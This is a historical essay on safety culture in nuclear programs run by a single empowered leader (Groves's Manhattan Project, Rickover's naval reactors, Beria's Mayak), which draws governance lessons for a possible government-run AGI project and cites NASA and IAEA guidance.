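# Single leaders of national AI programs and safety culture: lessons from the nuclear navy and the bomb projects

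## What it means to put one person in charge of a dangerous program

In the twentieth century, the United States twice gave one military officer unusual personal power over a nuclear program. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Admiral Hyman Rickover spent more than three decades running the program that put reactors into submarines and warships. The two programs have very different reputations for safety. The nuclear navy became famous for operating at sea without a reactor accident, while the plutonium works that Groves built released radioactive material that people living downwind learned about only decades later.

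Groves's and Rickover's programs ought to look more alike if putting one person in charge made a program safe or dangerous. Their circumstances explain some of the difference, because Groves had to finish a weapon during a world war and Rickover had decades to refine one kind of machine. But the phrase "one person in charge" also leaves out which powers the leader held, whether outsiders could see what the program was doing, and how the staff treated a danger that no inspector had noticed.

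Artificial intelligence has raised the question again. Private companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. A number of writers and official advisers have called for an AGI project that a government would own or direct, often with the Manhattan Project as the model. Anyone who sets up such a program has to decide who chooses its deadlines, who can hold back a system that fails a safety test, and who outside the program is told about the failure.

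### One manager and the alternatives

A single empowered manager is one named person who controls a program's money, staff and technical decisions and answers directly to the top of government. Groves came close to fitting this definition. According to the Nuclear Museum, he set the project's pace and priorities himself, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

Rickover supplied the classic argument for the arrangement. Responsibility, he told Congress in 1961, "may only reside and inhere in a single individual"; a person can share it or delegate it and still have all of it. Paul Cantonwine (2014), in *Caught in the Leadership Paradox*, quotes the test that Rickover drew from this: if nobody can point to the responsible person after a failure, there never was one. (Cantonwine edited a collection of Rickover's writings and admires him.)

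A committee does badly on that test because any member can say afterward that the others outvoted her. But a dissenting member has a vote that the chairman cannot simply overrule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, had five members at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The President's Commission that investigated the accident wanted to replace them with a single administrator at the head of the agency. In a paper sent out under Joseph Hendrie's signature, the regulators noted that the effect would be substantial, since the agency would no longer have a commission of five to make its final decisions. In this case accident investigators wanted one responsible head for a regulator, so the wish is not limited to people who build things.

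In a regulated industry, companies run the plants, and a separate agency sets conditions and can shut them down. *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that ideally the operator should be formally responsible for safety. The regulator should keep a certain "formality and separateness" toward the operator, and the government should guarantee the regulator enough money, enough power and freedom from interference. A ministry acts slowly on good and bad ideas alike, because one minister oversees many programs, finance officials control the budget, personnel rules constrain hiring, and a technical question may pass through several offices before anyone settles it.

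### Three kinds of authority

These arrangements differ mainly in how they assign delivery authority, technical authority and outside oversight. Delivery authority is the power to set a program's schedule, budget and goals. Technical authority is the power to set technical and safety standards, grant exceptions to them and stop work. Outside oversight is scrutiny by bodies that do not answer to the program's leader, such as a legislature, a regulator or an independent board.

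In a hypothetical case, a government program plans to start a new test reactor on Friday morning, and the president has announced the date. On Thursday afternoon, an inspector finds that a relief valve opens too late to keep the pressure in a cooling loop from becoming dangerous. A replacement will take three weeks.

Suppose one manager holds both delivery and technical authority, with no outside oversight, and an inspector finds a faulty valve in the reactor the day before a deadline. The manager can immediately order a new valve, find the money for it and tell the president herself that the date has moved. She can just as quickly sign an exception, start the reactor at low power with the faulty valve, and tell no one outside the building. No one can overturn either decision, so the outcome depends on her judgment and on whether the inspector is willing to bring her bad news so close to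 the deadline.

A program can instead divide authority between its manager and a chief engineer, who holds technical authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued for this split in *Report Volume I* (2003), after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It reasoned that program managers are by nature sensitive to cost and schedule, while the people who own the technical requirements are by nature more sensitive to rigor, so the owners should hold the power to waive a requirement. NASA separates the two roles this way in its governance handbook (2020) and pays its technical authorities from money that the program does not control.

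The manager of the test reactor would then have to ask for a waiver. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, an older guide, describes how this works. The ruling binds the manager, who can accept it, appeal to the next level up or withdraw the request. An unresolved dispute goes up level by level, to the head of the agency if necessary. The engineer's own superiors, not the program's, sign her performance appraisal, on the principle that nobody should grade their own work. These administrative details matter most, because an engineer who needs the manager's goodwill for her budget or promotion has no real veto.

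The NASA scheme also had a weakness. If a technical authority had only dissented from a manager's decision, the manager could generally go ahead "at risk" during the review, provided the next level up knew beforehand. If the decision was to start a reactor, the review could end after the reactor was already running.

A defender of the single manager can fairly reply that the engineer may refuse too often, since she loses nothing by refusing and will not have to explain the delay to the president. The NASA handbook leaves the program manager ultimately responsible for safe conduct and for success, so the manager answers for a result that someone else can block. Whether this is a flaw or the purpose of a check depends on whether one fears a needless delay more than an unsafe start.

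Outside oversight does little to change what happens on Friday if an independent board can only read the logs. The reactor still starts on time, and the board publishes its criticism in the spring. The manager may behave better, though, because she knows that the criticism is coming. A stronger form of oversight lets the outsider stop the reactor from starting. In 2002 a task force advising NASA proposed that an independent safety office hold one of "three keys" to every shuttle launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the scheme imperfect but agreed that someone independent should have the power to halt preparations. An overseer with a key has some technical authority, so the line between oversight and technical authority is not always clear.

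Groves had little of either check. He later said, in Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, that nobody in his superior's position should have let him "go freewheeling". Rickover's case is less clear. He made Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Energy Department office that designs, approves and oversees naval nuclear propulsion, famous for one-man rule. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board used the same office as one of its models of separated authority. Both descriptions may be accurate, if Rickover held one kind of authority tightly and other people held the rest.

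Secrecy complicates every version of the valve story. Compartmentalization, the rule that workers are told only what their jobs require, limits how much a spy or a careless talker can reveal, but it also makes problems harder for honest workers to notice. The inspector may know that the valve failed without knowing what it protects. The designer who does know may never hear of the failure, and the outside board may lack the clearance to ask. According to the Nuclear Museum, Manhattan Project workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Scientists rebelled, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on weekly colloquia because he thought hard problems needed open discussion. That discussion stayed within the laboratory and mostly among senior scientists.

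### Safety culture

All of these arrangements depend on the inspector recording the failure. If the inspector signs the form without doing so, the arrangement fails whether it relies on a manager, an engineer or an outside board. This is a matter of safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats danger when no rule or inspector forces it to act.

The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl disaster but did not define it until a 1991 report, known as INSAG-4. The report defines it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", receive "the attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers organizations as well as people, so a plant with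 careful operators but managers who reward only output would not meet it. It also requires attention to be proportionate, so a staff that worries equally about a stuck door and a stuck relief valve would not meet it either.

INSAG spelled out what this looks like in practice. Managers declare that safety overrides production and project schedules, and they do not base incentives on output alone. They treat errors mainly as something to learn from, and they discipline gross negligence without teaching people to hide mistakes. Staff ask what could go wrong before starting a task, and stop to think when something unexpected happens.

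The IAEA advisers wanted strong lines of authority, few and simple interfaces between units, and no confusion over shared responsibilities, all of which a single empowered manager can provide. They also wanted reviews by competent people outside the normal chain of command, internal safety units that report to senior management, and a regulator that nobody can pressure. Their advice calls for concentrated responsibility combined with several independent sources of judgment, which demands much more than appointing a strong leader.

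Safety culture can't be measured directly and has to be inferred from what people do. INSAG's members expected every organization to respond to their advice with "But this is what we do already", so they proposed judging attitudes by visible conduct, such as whether people follow the procedure when a quicker method is available and what the manager tells staff who are worried about a delayed restart.

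The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) explains why safety culture is hard to measure, using a scheme from the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein that divides culture into three layers. The surface layer is artefacts, which a visitor can see and hear. The middle layer is espoused values, such as the goals and philosophies that people state when asked. The deepest layer is basic assumptions, which people hold without being aware of them and which a questionnaire will mostly miss. The agency concluded that no obviously satisfactory measure exists and that any measurement must be indirect. It still recommended measuring culture with a broad set of indicators, partly because managers attend to whatever is measured.

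The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) pictures the same idea as an iceberg and warns that deference to authority can sit in the submerged part. This matters a great deal for programs with a dominant leader. Staff who do not want to seem difficult keep quiet, and the leader, hearing no objections, may conclude that there are none. New policies and procedures rarely fix this if the underlying assumptions do not change.

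A historian who infers a good safety culture from a good safety record cannot then use the culture to explain the record. This is true even if the IAEA advisers were right, as they may well have been, that a plant's safety performance reflects its safety culture in the long term. The historian needs separate evidence about the culture, ideally from how people handled a problem before anyone knew how it would turn out.

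### What a safety record can count

The US nuclear navy's safety record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that by 2003 the navy had passed 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, where a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−rN), which drops below 5 percent once rN exceeds about 3. A run of N reactor-years without an accident therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above roughly 3/N. For 5,500 reactor-years, that limit is about one accident in every 1,800 reactor-years. The count alone is consistent with a rate of one accident every 3,000 reactor-years as well as with a rate of zero.

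The choice of unit can also flip a comparison. By the board's figures, nuclear-powered warships had covered 127 million miles and the space shuttles some 420 million, but the shuttles had spent only about three years in orbit. The loss of two shuttles sounds rare per mile traveled, but not per year in orbit.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an accident. The Navy lost two nuclear-powered submarines, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, but counts neither loss as a reactor accident. Brandon Williams, who heads the federal agency that supports the program, wrote in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2026) that in over 179 million miles no American vessel has had a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed human health or the environment. On a natural reading, a small leak that hurt nobody would leave this record intact, and so would a leak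 whose harm nobody traced.

Counting worker deaths can lead to a different conclusion about a program's safety. Such deaths include those from falls and burns as well as from criticality accidents, which are unintended nuclear chain reactions that can give people nearby a fatal dose of radiation. Cancers that appear twenty years later are easier to overlook than deaths within days, and doctors can seldom attribute a particular case to a particular exposure. Measuring radioactive releases to the public is also difficult because it requires instruments outside the site and the freedom to publish the readings.

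Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are much more common than accidents, so there is more to learn from them. The IAEA's 2002 guidance treats them as a valuable source of learning. But the number reported depends on how candid staff are. A rising count may mean that a plant is getting worse or that its staff have started to trust their managers, and a count of zero is weak evidence of safety at a plant where people fear the boss. The same guidance calls accident counts passive and suggests adding measures of effort, such as the number of safety inspections senior managers carried out in the past month, which are easy to collect but also easy to inflate.

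Harm that comes to light decades later is the hardest part of a safety record to assess, and secret programs produce the most of it. Compartmentalization can keep harm out of the record without preventing it, so a secret program may appear to have a clean record until its files are opened. Any claim about such a program's safety should therefore state both the period it covers and the year when outsiders could first check it. For the American plutonium plants, those dates are decades apart.

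## The Manhattan Project under General Groves, 1942 to 1946

Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had earlier overseen construction of the Pentagon, directed the building of America's first plutonium plants. The Army put him in charge of the bomb project on September 17, 1942, and promoted him to brigadier general six days later, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On his first full day, he acquired 1,250 tons of uranium mined in the Belgian Congo, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*. By his second day, he was working to acquire the Tennessee land that became Oak Ridge, where the project would enrich uranium.

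### How Groves got his powers

Wartime factories filled orders by priority rating, and the War Production Board controlled the ratings. On September 19 Groves brought the board's head, Donald Nelson, a letter that Groves had written for him to sign, granting the project AAA, the highest rating. Nelson resisted, Groves threatened to go to President Roosevelt, and Nelson signed. The Y-12 National Security Complex, the weapons plant that still operates at Oak Ridge, calls the threat a bluff.

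Groves's staff could issue AAA ratings when they could justify them, but ordinary orders carried the lower rating AA-3. According to the priorities volume of the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization behind the project, this matched the rating of other war construction and was meant to avoid attracting attention. The rating for ordinary orders did not rise to AA-1 until July 1944.

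On September 23 Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, settled on a small committee to oversee the work. In its own report, the Military Policy Committee listed Bush, with the chemist James Conant as his alternate, an admiral, another Army general, and Groves "in executive charge of the work". Stimson had wanted seven or nine members, but Groves held out for three because he could keep three people well informed, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Military Policy Committee*. His reason was sensible, but it also meant that the committee learned about the project largely from Groves.

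Bush and Conant had real authority, and Bush had direct access to Roosevelt. But they wanted speed as much as Groves did. In November 1942, according to Atomic Archive, the committee took three processes for making bomb material straight to full scale, skipping the pilot plants, on the advice of Groves and Conant. Groves believed that the war required scientists to go from laboratory to production in record time. *The Manhattan Project*, the account published by the Energy Department's OSTI, acknowledges that this might bypass traditional scientific caution.

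Groves was also responsible for security, intelligence on the enemy and planning for the bomb's use, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. So the officer with the most to lose from bad news also controlled who could hear it. For safety, this probably mattered more than the AAA rating. *Nuclear History, Politics, and Futures from (A)toms-to(Z)oom* (Berliner and Hecla, 2021) reproduces a subordinate's description of Groves, usually credited to his deputy Kenneth Nichols. It presents him as an abrasive, extremely intelligent man who disregarded normal channels and "ruthlessly protected the overall project from other government agency interference". The subordinate was grateful for this protection because it made his own job easier.

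Congress spent about $2 billion on the project, mostly without knowing what the money was for. Stimson and Bush briefed three leaders of the House in February 1944 and four senators that June, when construction was already far along. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, began asking about the plants in 1943 but dropped the matter at Stimson's request. He got a full account only in April 1945, after becoming president.

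### Safety staff who could only advise

Groves's organization did take ordinary accidents seriously. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, maintenance workers had to climb into bins full of high-voltage parts. Engineers gave the newest bins five separate protections. One was a key that opened the door and could be removed from the power switch only when the current was off. The Army convened a board of investigation after every fatal accident.

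But the Manhattan District (1947) wrote in its safety volume that safety engineers "served in an advisory capacity" and that the officers in charge of construction or operations had full responsibility. The same officer therefore held both delivery authority and technical authority at every level, not only in Groves's office. For example, an engineer who objected to a scaffold could report it to the officer whose deadline depended on it.

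Secrecy kept out most of the outsiders who might have backed the engineer. Insurers and state labor inspectors normally visit factories and press for repairs, but the project turned most of them away. The Manhattan District admitted that security had cut off some of the normal pressures that foster accident prevention, and it added more inspections of its own in response. It did let outside experts into the towns it had built for its workers, but no comparable outsider examined the plants. The National Safety Council surveyed homes, schools and traffic at Oak Ridge and at Richland, beside the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, and the Army adopted about 95 percent of its recommendations.

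A separate medical section handled radiation hazards under Stafford Warren, a physician whom the Army brought in as an adviser in March 1943. According to the medical volume of the Manhattan District (1947), laboratories and in some cases whole plants were already using the hazardous materials when medical research on them began. Warren's doctors could recommend safety measures but had no line authority to order them.

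The project's doctors had to set exposure limits with little evidence. They adopted the existing national limit of 0.1 roentgen a day for radiation from outside the body (the roentgen is a unit of exposure to X-rays or gamma rays). They allowed one microgram, a millionth of a gram, of plutonium in the body. They based this on the radium limit of 0.1 microgram, which the US Public Health Service had set in 1941 after radium poisoned workers who painted luminous dials. The doctors estimated from animal experiments that plutonium was about a tenth as toxic as radium, so they allowed ten times as much. They had no conclusive evidence on uranium dust and used the limit for lead.

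The project took precautions to protect its workers. They wore film badges and pocket meters, gave blood and urine samples, and rotated out of the most dangerous jobs after short spells. But the medical researchers worked under the same secrecy as everyone else. Related projects could share only minimal information, which led to duplicated work, and the medical section had to ensure that only people entitled to its findings received them. According to the Nuclear Museum, the name of the new specialty, "health physics", also arose partly from secrecy. The health division at the University of Chicago, where physicists were designing the plutonium reactors, depended on the Army for money and for permission to do research. The Nuclear Museum describes pressure to accept the existing dose limits because construction had already begun.

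### Uranium in the next room

The best-known safety failure of compartmentalization happened at Oak Ridge. The main account comes from Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Because of the physics involved, the staff at Oak Ridge could not have guessed the danger.

A pile of uranium sustains a chain reaction only if k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, is at least 1. If k is above 1, one fission becomes k^n fissions after n generations, and a generation can take far less than a second. Bringing more uranium-235 together raises k because fewer neutrons escape before they hit another nucleus. Water can raise k a great deal because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are hundreds of times more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235. A bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235 metal needs roughly 50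 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but less than one kilogram can be enough if the uranium is dissolved in water and surrounded by more water.

The Army knew roughly how much material a bomb required and concluded that storage was safe because Oak Ridge would never hold that much purified uranium at one time. Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* explains that the Army did not know that water reduces the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction. The people at Los Alamos who did know had no reason to look at Oak Ridge's storerooms, and the rules discouraged them from asking.

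The danger of an explosion at Oak Ridge came to light because the plant kept getting its uranium assays wrong, despite repeated instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see for himself, though the Army objected that information from Los Alamos should stay there. Walking through the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it might explode. His question caused alarm, which Army officers took as proof that nobody should have let the information into the plant.

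Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to note every place where uranium would collect. One group of theorists calculated how much uranium could safely be kept in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but not those on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so the boxes on both sides had to be counted together.

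The simple remedies were to put cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the solutions and to space the boxes apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to hand over rules without the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules reliably without understanding them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to say if he ran into difficulty, that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up small groups to make their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant for separated uranium so that no single stuck valve could let too much uranium collect.

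Feynman told this story many years later, as entertainment, with himself as the lucky hero. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms only that he went to Oak Ridge briefly to help with safety. His remark that the plant would have "blown up" is probably too strong. Uranium solutions that go critical usually give off a burst of radiation and boil or splash apart, though the burst can still kill anyone nearby.

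If the account is broadly right, it supports arguments both for and against concentrated authority. One officer could set aside a security rule in five minutes, which a committee could hardly have done. But he could do so only after somebody told him what the rule was hiding, and no part of the safety organization had that job. Oppenheimer's sentence worked as an improvised veto that depended on his standing and on the Army's need for Los Alamos.

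Secrecy may not even have sped up the work. Feynman also ran a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who operated calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in the next three months. Feynman attributes the increase to the explanation, though the group had also learned to run several problems through the machines at once.

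### The record

The Manhattan District's own injury statistics are very good. Its employees and contractors worked 547,883,796 hours from January 1943 through June 1945, and it put their injury rates 62 percent below those of comparable private industry. It estimated that its safety program had saved 94 lives. The size of the District's advantage over private industry depends heavily on the comparison, as its figures for 1944 show.

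| Group | Lost-time injuries per million hours, 1944 |
|---|---|
| Manhattan District, construction | 6.50 |
| Army Corps of Engineers, new military construction | 10.51 |
| Private construction (Labor Department figures) | 27.70 |
| Manhattan District, plant operations | 8.09 |
| Army Ordnance Department plants | 6.50 |
| Chemical industry | 10.24 |
| All manufacturing | 18.40 |

The construction record compares well with every group in the table. The plants did only about a fifth better than the chemical industry, and worse than Army ordnance plants. Although the construction rate was good, applying the District's yearly rates to the hours worked implies somewhere between 35 and 75 construction deaths, far more than radiation is known to have caused at the time.

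These statistics also leave out the hazards that made the project unusual. They exclude Los Alamos and stop in June 1945. They count an injury only if it killed someone, permanently disabled them, or kept them from work the next day, so a radiation dose that might cause cancer in 1965 does not appear. The medical volume says that its methods gave "complete protection" to people working with reactors and plutonium, but nobody could have known that in 1947. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) was still examining which kinds of exposure estimate the surviving records could support.

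The worst chemical accident happened on September 2, 1944, at a pilot plant in the Philadelphia Navy Yard, where a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride burst and broke nearby steam pipes. The compound reacts with steam to form hydrofluoric acid, which burns flesh and lungs. The accident killed two engineers, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, and severely burned others. The project kept the real nature of the accident from the public for security reasons.

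Two physicists at Los Alamos died after accidents in experiments, done by hand, to measure how close a plutonium core was to going critical. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working at night, without a colleague, stacking neutron-reflecting bricks around a core. He dropped one onto it and died 25 days later. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using the blade of a screwdriver to hold the gap open, when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later, and the seven other people in the room also received doses of radiation.

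Slotin had been around this sort of informality before at Oak Ridge, where Hyman Rickover would come to study reactors in 1946. The directors of the first reactor there had left strict instructions that it should not go critical until they arrived in the morning. *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor* (Snell and Weinberg, 1964) recounts how the night crew kept loading uranium, reached the critical point sooner than anyone had calculated, and had Slotin knock on the directors' doors at four in the morning in November 1943. The paper presents this as a story about enthusiasm, and nobody came to harm, but the crew had not left itself enough margin to obey a safety instruction.

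People living near Hanford had no choice about their exposure to its radiation. The plant dissolved irradiated uranium in acid to extract plutonium, which released iodine-131. This isotope falls on pasture, passes into milk and collects in the thyroid gland. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so storing the uranium before dissolving it greatly reduced the release. One-sixteenth of the iodine-131 remains after 32 days, and about one part in 2,400 after 90. In 1945 Hanford shortened the wait to supply Los Alamos with plutonium sooner. A reconstruction in the 1990s estimated that the plant released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 through 1947, most of it in 1945. The Three Mile Island accident released roughly 15. Hanford's staff monitored the air around the plant but did not share the readings with the neighbors.

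The project showed somewhat more foresight at Trinity, the bomb test in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. Two Los Alamos physicists had warned about radioactive dust, and Captain James Nolan, a laboratory doctor, took a medical plan to Groves. Nolan recalled that Groves asked whether he was some kind of Hearst propagandist, meaning a newspaper scaremonger. The plan went ahead anyway. Monitors followed the cloud, and soldiers waited with trucks to evacuate people if necessary. They evacuated nobody, and the Army told residents that an ammunition store had exploded.

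Monitors measured around 15 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles away. Someone standing there would have passed the plant workers' daily limit in 24 seconds. A family the planners had missed was living nearby. Five days after the test, in a frank report that stayed secret, Warren told Groves that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any similar test take place at least 150 miles from people.

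Project doctors could not directly measure the plutonium in a living worker's body, so they measured it in urine. They injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the amount in urine corresponded to the amount in the body. The first patient, in April 1945, was Ebb Cade, a construction worker in the Oak Ridge hospital after a car accident. He received 4.7 micrograms, almost five times the limit for workers. A federal inquiry in the 1990s found that doctors had injected 18 people by 1947, nearly all of them without their informed consent. Senior medical staff were close to this research. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* cites a letter in which Robert Stone, the head of health at Chicago, invited Warren and others to an all-day meeting on plutonium in May.

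### DuPont's extra tubes

The chemical company DuPont, which designed and ran the Hanford plant, brought habits from more than a century of making explosives. The Chicago physicists wanted about 1,500 fuel tubes in each reactor. DuPont's engineers insisted on room for 2,004 in case the calculations had missed something, which some of the physicists thought wasted time and steel.

In September 1944 the first Hanford reactor started up, ran for some hours and then lost power until it stopped. After sitting idle, it started again and failed in the same way. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons strongly. Most of it comes from the decay of iodine-135, a fission product with a half-life of under seven hours, so the xenon built up only after the reactor had run for a while, and it decayed once the reactor stopped. The smaller Oak Ridge reactor ran at too low a power to make the effect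 obvious. DuPont loaded the extra tubes, which raised k enough to overcome the xenon, and Hanford produced plutonium in time for the Trinity test.

This margin saved the schedule rather than anyone's health. It still counts in Groves's favor, because he had recruited DuPont and deferred to its engineers. The Manhattan District also encouraged contractors to keep their parent companies' safety procedures wherever these applied. Some of the credit for Groves's safety record may therefore belong to firms that had learned about safety elsewhere.

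### Questions that stayed inside

Members of the project settled its largest safety questions among themselves. In 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, planned to build the first reactor in the Argonne forest outside the city. A labor dispute delayed construction there, so Compton let Enrico Fermi assemble the reactor under the stands of a university sports field in the middle of Chicago. He did not ask the university's president. Compton later explained that the president would have had to say no, which he thought was the wrong answer. Groves had misgivings but did not stop the work.

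Fermi had good grounds for confidence. A small fraction of the neutrons from fission emerge seconds late, and as long as k stays very close to 1, they limit how fast the reaction can grow. On December 2, 1942, he held k so near to 1 that power took a minute or more to double, with cadmium rods ready to shut the reactor down. The experiment worked, but the only people who had judged its risk were people who wanted to run it, and that practice continued. The medical volume records that the Chicago laboratory never organized a disaster plan, because the university considered one unnecessary given the safety features.

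In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing heat that would set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. The burning could spread only if, at some temperature a bomb could reach, fusion added energy to the air faster than the air lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, soon concluded that this could not happen.

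Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full argument that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after three bombs had gone off. They chose pessimistic values for the unknown reaction rates and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But they concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of a satisfactory experimental basis made further work "highly desirable". They were right about the atmosphere, and there is no sign that anyone fudged the result. The procedure was weak, however, because no group without a stake in the bomb checked the reasoning before Trinity.

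Scientists who objected to how the government meant to use the bomb met the same obstacles. In May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee, an advisory group of officials and scientists, to consider the bomb's use and its control after the war. Groves was not a member but attended. On June 1 the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later seven scientists at Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck took their report to Washington, but Stimson was unavailable, so Franck left it with an assistant. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, considered the idea and replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

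In July Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the project, gathered 70 signatures on a petition asking the president to weigh his moral responsibility. Szilard agreed to send it through official channels, and it went from Compton to Nichols and then to Groves, who held it until August 1. Truman was abroad, and the petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. Truman might well have ignored it, but Groves controlled when it would arrive, even though it questioned his own program. A warning about reactor safety would have gone through the same channels.

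### Groves, secrecy or the war

The war explains Hanford's iodine releases fairly well. The pressure for plutonium shortened the cooling time, and estimated releases fell by roughly four-fifths in 1946. The war is a poor explanation for the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin, because Japan had announced its surrender a week before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's came nine months later. Secrecy does not explain their deaths either, since Slotin understood the hazard as well as anyone. Los Alamos admired nerve and improvisation, and it let experts do by hand what they could have done by remote control. The laboratory stopped the practice after Slotin's death.

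Secrecy best explains the unsafe storerooms at Oak Ridge. The hazard was understood within the project and the fix was cheap, but the rules kept that knowledge from the people who could have applied it. Secrecy also explains why no one complained about harm outside the fences. Groves did not invent wartime secrecy, but he enforced compartmentalization unusually thoroughly, so he bears part of the blame for Oak Ridge.

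Groves's influence is harder to isolate because there was never a second Manhattan Project under someone else. The closest available test is to compare sites. Los Alamos, Hanford and Chicago shared a general, a war and much the same secrecy, but they behaved quite differently. At Hanford, DuPont built in margins against unknown errors, while Chicago put a reactor under a sports stand and never wrote a disaster plan. Within the sites, the habits of whoever ran each one seem to have mattered more than Groves did. Outside the sites, decisions from above seem to have mattered more. DuPont's caution did not keep radioactive iodine off the pastures around Hanford, where the schedule was set from above and the people who drank the milk could not object to it.

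## Secret plutonium production after the war, 1945 to 1989

After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both made plutonium in secret. Joseph Stalin put the Soviet bomb project under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, who had more personal power than Groves had. Congress transferred the American plants from the Army to a civilian commission with five members. If the wartime program was careless with its neighbors because it had a dominant leader, the commission should have done much better than Beria. It did do better, but it also deliberately released radioactive iodine over farmland, and the public did not find out for 36 years.

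### Beria's powers

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created a Special Committee for the bomb with Beria as chairman. An edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), Stalin's small war cabinet, gave Beria's committee its own staff, budget and account at the State Bank. The committee decided how much money and how many workers the project needed, and the state planners had to provide them. Finance officials were not allowed to register the project's staff.

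Under the edict, nobody without special permission had "any right whatsoever to interfere" in the project's operations or to demand information about its work. Beria also took charge of foreign intelligence on atomic bombs.

Beria formally had eight colleagues on the committee, including the physicists Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, but disagreeing with him was dangerous. That November Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was conducting an orchestra without understanding the score, and asked to leave. Stalin let him go, and the next year Kapitsa was removed as director of his institute.

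Beria controlled the project largely through the police. The Nuclear Museum describes him as both the project's political director and chief of the secret police. He gave up the police ministry in January 1946, but several of its generals stayed with the project. The ministry was also a huge builder. The historian Kate Brown calls it the country's largest industrial employer in 1945, with 23 percent of the non-farm workforce, according to a review of her book *Plutopia* in La Vie des idées (2026).

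A reported 70,000 inmates from 12 labor camps built the first Soviet plutonium works, now called Mayak, in the southern Urals (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993, *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia*). Beria ordered foreign nationals off the site as a security risk, but the construction managers needed them to meet their deadlines and housed them in separate outer zones instead.

### Mayak's workers

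Mayak started its first reactor in June 1948 and had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb by August 1949. This rush exposed its workers to high levels of radiation. *Mayak Health Report* (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli, 2008) states that the average worker at the reactor plant received a radiation dose of 0.936 sievert in 1949 alone. Most people receive two or three thousandths of a sievert a year from natural sources. The Manhattan Project's limit of 0.1 roentgen a day works out to roughly 0.3 sievert over a working year, so the average reactor worker at Mayak received about three times the American limit. At the chemical plant, where workers extracted plutonium from dissolved fuel, the average dose stayed above 0.7 sievert a year from 1949 through 1953.

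*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, a statistical study of these workers, attributes their exposure to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. Brown, in *Empire of Calamity*, blames deliberate choices. In her account, managers saved money on training and radiation monitoring, while security officials made workers memorize blueprints and kept them ignorant of what the materials could do to them. Ignorance could plausibly explain why workers inhaled some of the plutonium dust, but it does not explain their gamma ray exposure well. Mayak had adopted sanitary rules in 1948 and gave its workers film badges, and production continued even though someone at the plant was reading them. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* reports that 43 of the 22,377 Mayak workers it follows suffered acute radiation sickness.

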